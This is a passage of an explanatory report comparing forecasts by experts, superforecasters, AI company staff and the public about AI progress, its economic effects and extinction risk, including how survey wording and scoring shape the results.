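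Navier–Stokes, the problem about the equations of fluid flow, was indeed solved first, although by a different company. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents an internal AI system's proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The result surprised the company's own researchers, who had set the system to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems a week earlier. One of them, Noam Brown, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

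The panel's next forecast on the subject was also too low. The journalist Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that superforecasters in the thirteenth survey gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, did little better than the superforecasters. He had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

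Superforecasters knew the first result when they made the second forecast, so the panel's two forecasts can be multiplied without assuming that the events were independent. Someone who gave 10% each time would have put the chance of both events at about 1%. That is a serious miss, but the two forecasts were about the most spectacular AI results of the year and were not a random pair.

Some panelists pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. If the question depends on the award, the 2027 forecast could still resolve as "no" and the 2030 forecast as "yes". One panelist also noted that AI's contribution had to be something people would probably not have produced without it. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof is correct,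 Navier–Stokes will be the clearer test of AI's contribution.

### Programming and METR's time horizon

The panel's forecasts of AI programming ability also soon proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

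A comment on that post cautions that the test contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best four models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that some AI could already solve.

With only 15 problems, a model's score depends partly on luck. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in general would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. But the forecasts were for the highest score by any model, and laboratories test many models, so a good forecaster would have allowed for the chance that one of them got lucky. One quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, much higher than the median forecast.

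The panel also forecast METR's time horizon for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. The three groups expected it to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

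That was already above the lay respondents' median and within half an hour of the other two groups' medians, with nearly eight months left. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months from May, the rate Manifold's traders had expected for the 50% horizon, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every eight months, it would reach about 6 hours, still well above every group's median.

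### AI forecasters and superforecasters

The institute compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters on ForecastBench. In its fifth survey, it asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' median, and the superforecasters gave the earliest date. They were in effect the subject experts on this question, and so far their date looks the most accurate.

Many of the superforecasters nevertheless thought the milestone would mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) collects their reasons from the survey. Superforecasters last answered the benchmark's questions in 2024, so the institute has to compare their scores with those of AI systems on different questions, adjusting for difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to records matters more than judgement. New AI systems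 also enter every two weeks, and one panelist wrote that eventually one would reach the milestone by chance. These points are fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the matter.

When Good Judgment published its reply in early 2026, superforecasters still clearly led the best AI system on questions taken from prediction markets, scoring 0.40 against 0.59 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. On questions generated from data, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, so one lucky entry is unlikely to explain the result.

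However, panelists forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters, and the July results are more consistent with a tie. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which will make the comparison firmer. A separate contest on Metaculus also suggests a tie. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual people still took the top four places in summer 2026.

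Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He adds that nobody yet knows how well this holds for other kinds of questions, such as how one event would change the probability of another. If AI forecasters go from tying with the best humans to beating them in the next few months, the superforecasters' median forecast will have been a year or two too late, the experts' about four years too late and the public's about seven.

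Another question remains open because of its exact wording. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models. A panelist who had forecast an early date could reasonably see the suspension as support for that forecast, but without a clear rule, forecasters could claim every near miss as a success.

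### Why early results exaggerate the error

A perfectly calibrated panel can look biased for years, because the milestones that arrive early are the first to settle forecasts. Suppose the panel gives each of 20 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by 2035. By the end of 2027, about two will have arrived, both at least seven years before their median dates. Anyone who looks only at those two will conclude that the panel always underestimates AI. The correct test is to score all 20 forecasts for 2027, which together implied about two arrivals.

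The same thing happens with forecasts of record benchmark scores, even when they are all for the same date. A forecast can be counted as too low as soon as a score passes it, but it can't be counted as too high until the deadline, because a new model might still reach it. In December 2026, the only end-of-year forecasts from the panel that can already be counted as wrong are those that were too low.

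Many of the panel's other forecasts concern slower changes. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2027 and 25% in 2040. The experts thought that AI would use 4% of US electricity in 2027 and that self-driving cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. They also expected people with up to a year's experience, including new graduates, to remain about 7% of new hires at large technology companies through 2040. If drug approval or office habits change more slowly than experts expect, the overestimates will become clear only as those dates pass. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made similar overestimates about hydrogen and carbon capture.

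This bias can explain some of the early misses but probably not all of them. On average, one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, so the Navier–Stokes result alone proves little. The superforecasters' second miss on the same subject is harder to excuse, because they had just seen how capable the newest systems were. The programming forecasts proved too low within weeks. But all of these results come from mathematics, programming and forecasting, where computers can check answers easily and models improve together. They provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of the panel's forecasts of how people will use AI.

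### How the panel has changed its mind

The institute asked one question in both the first survey, in the summer of 2025, and the eighth, in April and May 2026. Panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average answers of people who took both surveys were:

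| Group | First survey | Eighth survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their views the most and closed about half of their gap with the experts. In the first survey they most often thought AI would be a technology of the decade, but by the eighth they most often thought it would be a technology of the century. The public's views hardly changed, and the public was also less inclined than the other groups to think AI's effects would be good.

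The shift was less uniform than the averages suggest. Among experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, so much of the movement cancelled out. All of it came before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, so the panel's views may have changed more since May than in the previous nine months.

The eighth survey also produced the panel's first dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they will, the median expert put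 the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

News reports can easily mistake 2050 for the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. It is the median only for the cases in which AGI arrives this century. Combining the experts' two median answers gives a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (Medians from different people needn't combine exactly, but the direction is clear.)

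Even 2050 is later than 2047, the year machine-learning researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, though HLMI includes physical work. The two groups of experts are different, and the panel's question also requires most panelists to agree that AGI has arrived. Leaders of AI companies had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

### The disputed 23%

The institute can score forecasts about vague ideas such as AGI by asking people to predict what panelists will say, but in the first survey this method led to a misreported result. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress was slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer on its own. In their first version, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario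 and a 28% chance of the slow one.

The survey had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with noticing the mistake. He separates three questions that the paper had treated as one: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of panelists will choose it.

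The answers can be far apart. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is

$$s = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

With *p* at 23%, *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%, the expected share is 36%. If the expert answers 23% and expects the panel to be unanimous and right, *p* is 23%. If he gives the same answer but expects 10% of the panel to choose wrongly either way, *p* is about 16%, and if he expects 20% to, it is 5%. Readers can't tell from the published average which of these the experts believed.

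The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores such answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. Under a rule based on absolute error, the best answer in the example would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. As titotal points out, hardly anyone would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering a different question from the one asked. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, while others probably guessed at the vote.

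The institute corrected its paper, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended asking about a vote. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has advanced, so a direct forecast of "rapid progress" could never be scored, whereas votes can be counted. He also thought the mistake had little effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several questions. Titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands, but argued that this was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole. He suggested asking for the plain probability first, then adding a scorable question about the vote.

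Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Panelists had only three scenarios to choose from, so those who expected less progress than the slow one describes had to choose it anyway, and its description may have led them to think of faster progress as slow.

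## What AI company staff, AI experts and the public expect, in polls of 2025 and 2026

Few of the monthly panel's experts work at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. In August 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, asked 1,334 of its staff what they expected of AI by 2030, and the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. The staff expected much faster progress than the public did. In other recent polls, AI experts were far more hopeful than the public that AI's effects would be good.

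### Anthropic's survey

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 39% of the adults and 91% of the AI company staff surveyed expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can already do, so they disagree mainly about the future.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
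| Share of their own work hours AI will be able to do by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The adults in the second and third rows are people with jobs, and those in the last row use AI at work.

In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report, Park (2026) explains that respondents considered eight tasks, from everyday emails to the Nobel-level discovery. They said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any employer used it. Half of the adults answered about 2030 and half about 2027. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults chose "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues left them out. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The adults also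 came from an online panel that people join by choice, and weighting can't fully correct for that self-selection.

When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof between the two polls, but the figures can't show whether the news changed anyone's mind.

The gap in work hours partly reflects the jobs people do. A roofer and a programmer who agree about the future of AI should still give different answers about their own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, people in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the least of their work, and people in technology, business and finance expected it to take over more. The Nobel question doesn't have this problem because everyone judged the same thing,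 and the gap was about as wide.

Most of the staff also expected US unemployment, then 4.2%, to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected 8% or less. People who thought AI would do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was almost equally steep in both groups. Sacher and colleagues take this to mean that the two groups have much the same idea of how automation affects jobs but differ about how much automation is coming. That is plausible, but some people give high numbers to every question about AI, which could produce the same pattern even if they had never thought about how automation affects unemployment.

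### Why 39% is not a probability

The 39% is a share of people, and we can infer little from it about how likely those people think the discovery is. If every adult gave the discovery a 45% chance, they would all say they didn't expect it, and the poll result would be 0%. With a 55% chance, the result would be 100%.

If people say they expect an event whenever they think it more likely than not, a share *s* of such answers puts only loose limits on the group's average probability $\bar{p}$:

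$$\frac{s}{2} \;\le\; \bar{p} \;\le\; \frac{1+s}{2}$$

The average probability could lie between about 20% and 70% for the adults, and between about 46% and 96% for the staff. The lower limits assume that those who said yes thought the event barely more likely than not, and that the rest thought it impossible. The upper limits assume that those who said yes were certain, and that the rest put the probability just under 50%. The ranges overlap, so the two groups could have had the same average, although that is very unlikely.

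If AI makes a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 91% of the staff will have been right, but nobody will be able to tell whether they were well calibrated, because a person who was 51% sure gave the same answer as one who was 99% sure. Analysts could count each yes as a forecast of 100% and each no as 0%, but that would penalise people for a certainty they never expressed. To measure calibration, pollsters would have to ask for probabilities.

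### From tasks to growth rates

Sacher and colleagues also calculated how fast the economy would grow in 2030 if each respondent were right. They used a model that the five of them had published a month earlier in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). In the model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and forces some workers to look for jobs in other occupations. The inputs were each respondent's answers about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs.

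The median result was growth of 5.4% a year for the adults and 17.1% for the staff. At 17.1%, the economy would double about every four and a half years. The staff's figure is higher than the 15% in the model's "extreme" scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Respondents did not have to name a growth rate, and people who are asked for one directly give much lower figures. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public for one. The median forecast in each group was 2.5% a year, slightly above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term.

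The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect growth between these extremes. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is more reasonable to expect. They think the explosion in AI's abilities that technologists predicted is already under way, but that it will affect the economy with long delays.

| Source of the figure | Annual US growth |
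|---|---|
| Five groups asked directly, median of each | 2.5% |
| Economists, if AI advances rapidly | 3.5% |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% |
| US adults' answers, put through the model | 5.4% |
| Anthropic staff's answers, put through the model | 17.1% |

Karger and colleagues recruited their AI employees from the organisations behind the most advanced models, so those employees should resemble Anthropic's staff. Yet they forecast 2.5%, while the answers from Anthropic's staff implied 17.1%. Much of the gap probably comes from the method. Many people who expect AI to do most of their work don't seem to conclude that the economy will grow several times faster than usual, but the model calculates such growth from their answers. Anthropic's staff may also expect more than their counterparts elsewhere, and they answered a few months later, after more rapid progress. Those differences can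 hardly explain a sevenfold gap, and the public's figure also doubled between the two studies.

The model's conclusion could still be the better one, since people may not have worked out what their beliefs imply. But it depends heavily on questions that people find hard to answer accurately. Park reports that beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference between 5.4% and 17.1%, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. If the staff also overestimate their time savings, the 17.1% is too high.

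### Forecasts for rapid progress

Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, which avoids the confusion over votes that spoiled a similar question in the monthly panel's first survey. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress.

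If progress is rapid, the economists expect annual growth of 3.5%. They also expect the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. Experts attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but all have precedents. The American economy grew about as fast after the Second World War, and labor force participation was about as low before most women took paid work.

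So even if AI outdoes people at most things by 2030, the economists expect less growth than the ordinary American's answers imply when put into Anthropic's model. Their reasons for expecting the economy to stay close to its usual path included slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies. Their forecasts were much more spread out under the rapid scenario, which suggests they were far from sure of the 3.5%.

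Opinions varied more within each of the five groups than between them. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they expected such AI at different times. Anthropic's method would miss much of that disagreement, because its model produces the same growth rate for two people who agree about what AI will do at work but disagree about how the wider economy will respond.

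### Whether the effects will be good

The best-known comparison of how favourably experts and the public view AI's effects is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew had surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States, had written for or spoken at a conference on AI in 2023 or 2024, and said that their work concerned AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the share in each group who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years:

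| Effect on | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The jobs row is easy to misread. It concerns how people do their work, and both groups were gloomier about how much work there would be. Fewer jobs was the expectation of 64% of the adults and 39% of the experts, while only 5% and 19% expected more. Among the experts, then, those who foresaw a loss of jobs outnumbered those who foresaw a gain by two to one, although nearly three quarters thought AI would be good for the way people work. (Stanford HAI also reports that experts on the monthly panel expected AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030. The panel's median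 was 18%.)

Pew also asked about AI's effect on the country as a whole. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reported that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected it to be positive. About twice as many of the public expected a negative effect as a positive one, which leaves around half who chose neither.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel a similar question in April and May 2026. 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts' figure is almost the same as in Pew's survey, but the public's is 25 points higher.

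Americans do not seem to have grown much more hopeful in between. In an October 2026 poll of more than 7,300 adults, reported in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026), an index of feeling about AI stood at 42 out of 100, more negative than positive. People expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. The panel's lay respondents were unusual because most had put a lot of effort into earlier forecasting studies, which probably explains part of their higher figure. The gap between experts and the public was 39 points in Pew's survey and about 16 on the panel, so it matters which poll a quoted gap comes from.

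On the panel, 72.7% of experts and 48.6% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems, and 58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public thought it would make people better at making difficult decisions. But 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

### Why the groups differ

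Many AI researchers assume that people distrust AI because they know little about it, according to a University College London survey described in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. But British research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that people have nuanced views of what AI might do to society, and that these views don't depend on technical knowledge.

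A survey of 51,993 Americans also counts against ignorance as the cause of the fear. Anthropic ran it in November and December 2025, with respondents recruited through YouGov. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 64% worried that AI would cost jobs, and the worry rose with education. If ignorance caused the worry, one would expect it to fall with education, though a degree is not the same as knowledge of AI.

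Knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the difference over speed. Anthropic's staff often try models before their release, so they have evidence that outsiders lack. They also see far more of AI in ordinary use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as its employees, although *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) adds that the agents spent 80% of their time waiting for a person to reply. Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that those employees' output rose as they took up new tools. Staff who have seen this happen have a reason to expect it elsewhere, although an AI company may be a poor guide to a hospital or a building firm.

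Using AI does not seem to make people think well of its effects. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that Americans are willing to use AI for daily chores but have lasting worries about its effects on society. In Anthropic's survey, the adults who used AI at work reported much smaller time savings than the staff did. They may have used it less, or for work that suited it less, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from practice and how much from the job.

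The staff may have expected fast progress before they joined. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and few people would apply to such a company if they thought AI was overrated. This self-selection could produce much of the 91% even if the staff had no inside knowledge. To measure its effect, researchers would have to survey people before they entered the field and again some years later.

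The staff also have money at stake. Anthropic has since become a public company worth about $1 trillion, and employees who own its shares gain when investors believe in rapid progress. Still, most of them predicted unemployment above 12%, which reflects badly on their product, although it also implies that the product is powerful. Karger and colleagues provide a better test of whether financial interest affects forecasts. The AI company employees in their study had much more to gain from high growth forecasts than the academic economists did, but both groups' median growth forecast was 2.5%.

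Superforecasters expected even better effects from AI than experts did, although they were not chosen for the panel because they worked in AI and have no particular stake in AI companies. Selection into AI work and financial interest therefore cannot fully explain why experts expect better effects than the public does. In the panel's first surveys, superforecasters also generally expected slightly slower progress than experts did, so their optimism did not come from a belief in fast progress.

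The remaining explanation is different exposure to harm. Pew Research Center (2025) found that male AI experts were more optimistic about AI than female ones, though both knew the field. The survey does not show why, but women may expect to bear more of the harm. Differences in exposure also fit the finding that experts and the public were furthest apart on jobs and the economy, where one person's gain can be another's loss, and closest on elections, where everybody lives with the result. Medical care fits less well, because everyone can fall ill and exposure should therefore differ little, yet the gap was 40 points. Exposure also cannot explain the views of Anthropic's staff, who expected AI to take over most of their own work and still predicted the fastest progress. Selection and what they see at work are likelier causes, but no poll so far separates the two.

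### What 2030 will settle

Official statistics will show whether some of these forecasts were right. The clearest test will be unemployment in 2030, which most Anthropic staff expected to exceed 12% and most American workers expected to be 8% or less. Both majorities will have been wrong if it is between 8% and 12%.

Economic growth will also be known, but it can only reveal large effects of AI. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the size of the US economy at the start of 2030 in each of Anthropic's scenarios as $33.56 trillion without AI, $34.10 trillion with modest change, $36.34 trillion with substantial change and $44.44 trillion with extreme change. The extreme scenario would be obvious, but the modest one is only 1.6% above the scenario without AI, a difference that an ordinary recession would hide.

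The forecasts for rapid progress, including the economists' 3.5%, can be judged right or wrong only if AI reaches that scenario by 2030. Even then, the economists' forecasts for participation and wealth run to 2050, so they can't be fully checked before that year. Their estimate that AI will cause half of the fall in participation can't be checked directly against any statistic, because it depends on how many people would have worked without AI.

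Someone will have to judge whether AI can make a Nobel-level discovery. People could already disagree about whether the Navier–Stokes proof counts, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The share of work that AI can do is also a matter of judgment. Pollsters can ask the same people again in 2030, but they will still be relying on workers' estimates of their own jobs.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares firms' predictions of their own AI use with what they later reported to the Census Bureau between 2023 and 2026. Adoption was slower than the firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to their predictions. The firms had an advantage over a person guessing at the economy of 2030, because they were predicting their own behaviour and could correct their predictions as they went.

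Statistics can't settle whether AI's effect has been "positive", because people can value the same results differently. If growth rises to 4% and labor force participation falls to 55%, someone who cares more about income could disagree with someone who cares more about having a job. In a survey reported in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026), experts gave more weight to AI's benefits than to its risks. If experts and the public weigh the same results differently, part of the gap in Pew's survey would remain even if they agreed on every forecast.

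The same holds for what governments should do. In the study by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The public favoured all three. Evidence on what each policy costs and achieves could narrow that disagreement, but people would still have to decide how much growth they would give up to guarantee everyone a job.

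## Probability estimates of human extinction from AI

Unlike forecasts of unemployment in 2030, estimates of the risk of human extinction can never be checked against statistics. AI researchers, superforecasters and members of the public have all estimated the probability of extinction from AI, and their median answers range from 10% down to 1 in 30 million. Much of that range comes from how the question was asked.

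### What each group said

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked each machine-learning researcher one of three versions of the question. The basic version was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second specified human inability to control AI as the cause, and the third specified that the outcome would occur within 100 years. The 2022 tournament used a narrower definition, counting only cases where AI caused extinction or reduced the world's population below 5,000. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the medians for the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters.

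| Group | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 machine-learning researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | No limit | 5% |
| 661 machine-learning researchers | The same, because people can't control AI | No limit | 10% |
| 655 machine-learning researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% |
| 29 AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
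| 88 superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 912 college graduates | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 2% |

Someone who expects AI to take permanent control but leave people alive would give a high probability for the researchers' question and a low one for the tournament's. The 5% and the 3% are therefore estimates for different outcomes.

Respondents also disagreed much more than the medians suggest. The researchers' mean answers to the three versions were 16.2%, 19.4% and 14.4%, far above the medians, because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the basic version ranged from 0% to 70%. The tournament's participants were even further apart in relative terms. The figures in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the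 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* imply that, excluding answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

The researchers' answers are not fully coherent either. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the people who read the version about control gave higher answers on average. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, and chance would produce a difference in means this large less than 1% of the time. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a limit of 100 years lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, which could be chance. Researchers may think nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

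Researchers' estimates of the risk also changed independently of their forecasts of timing. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers to the two extinction questions stayed at 5% and 10%. On a separate question about HLMI's long-run effects, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

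Individuals' public estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have given estimates of about 10–25% in interviews. It adds that in March 2026 the average Metaculus forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. These people didn't all answer the same question, and those who volunteer a number aren't a representative sample of any larger group.

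The monthly panel has estimated the probability of a less extreme outcome, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a similar outcome a 12% chance and its superforecasters gave it a 2.13% chance, without assuming any rate of progress.

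### Why nobody can score them

Human extinction can happen at most once, so there is no set of similar cases in which to count how often a 3% forecast came true. If it does happen, nobody will be left to count. (Disempowerment is a partial exception, because people might survive to notice it.)

Humanity's survival to 2100 would provide little evidence about which group's estimate was better. The superforecasters gave survival a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts gave it 97%, a ratio of only 1.03 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour. A person who now trusts the two groups equally should, after 78 years of survival, be 50.7% sure that the superforecasters' estimate was better. Extinction would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

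Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case forecasts of 0% will score best, even if the true risk was 50%.

The problem also weakens incentives. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Researchers have looked for such proxies anyway, but they need to know whether people's estimates reflect stable beliefs before asking which forecasters to trust.

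### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates as a comparison sample for its forecasting tournament, and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). When the graduates gave their estimates as percentages, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then gave their estimates by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. These were lower than in the original survey by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, respectively.

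The institute changed both the answer format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. People asked for a percentage may tend to choose a number between 1 and 99, and so write 1% or 5% when they mean "extremely unlikely". The examples about lightning and presidents may lower answers by making 1 in 20 look very high. Readers of the institute's announcement proposed separating the two effects by pairing percentages with rare events, and odds with everyday ones such as the roll of a die.

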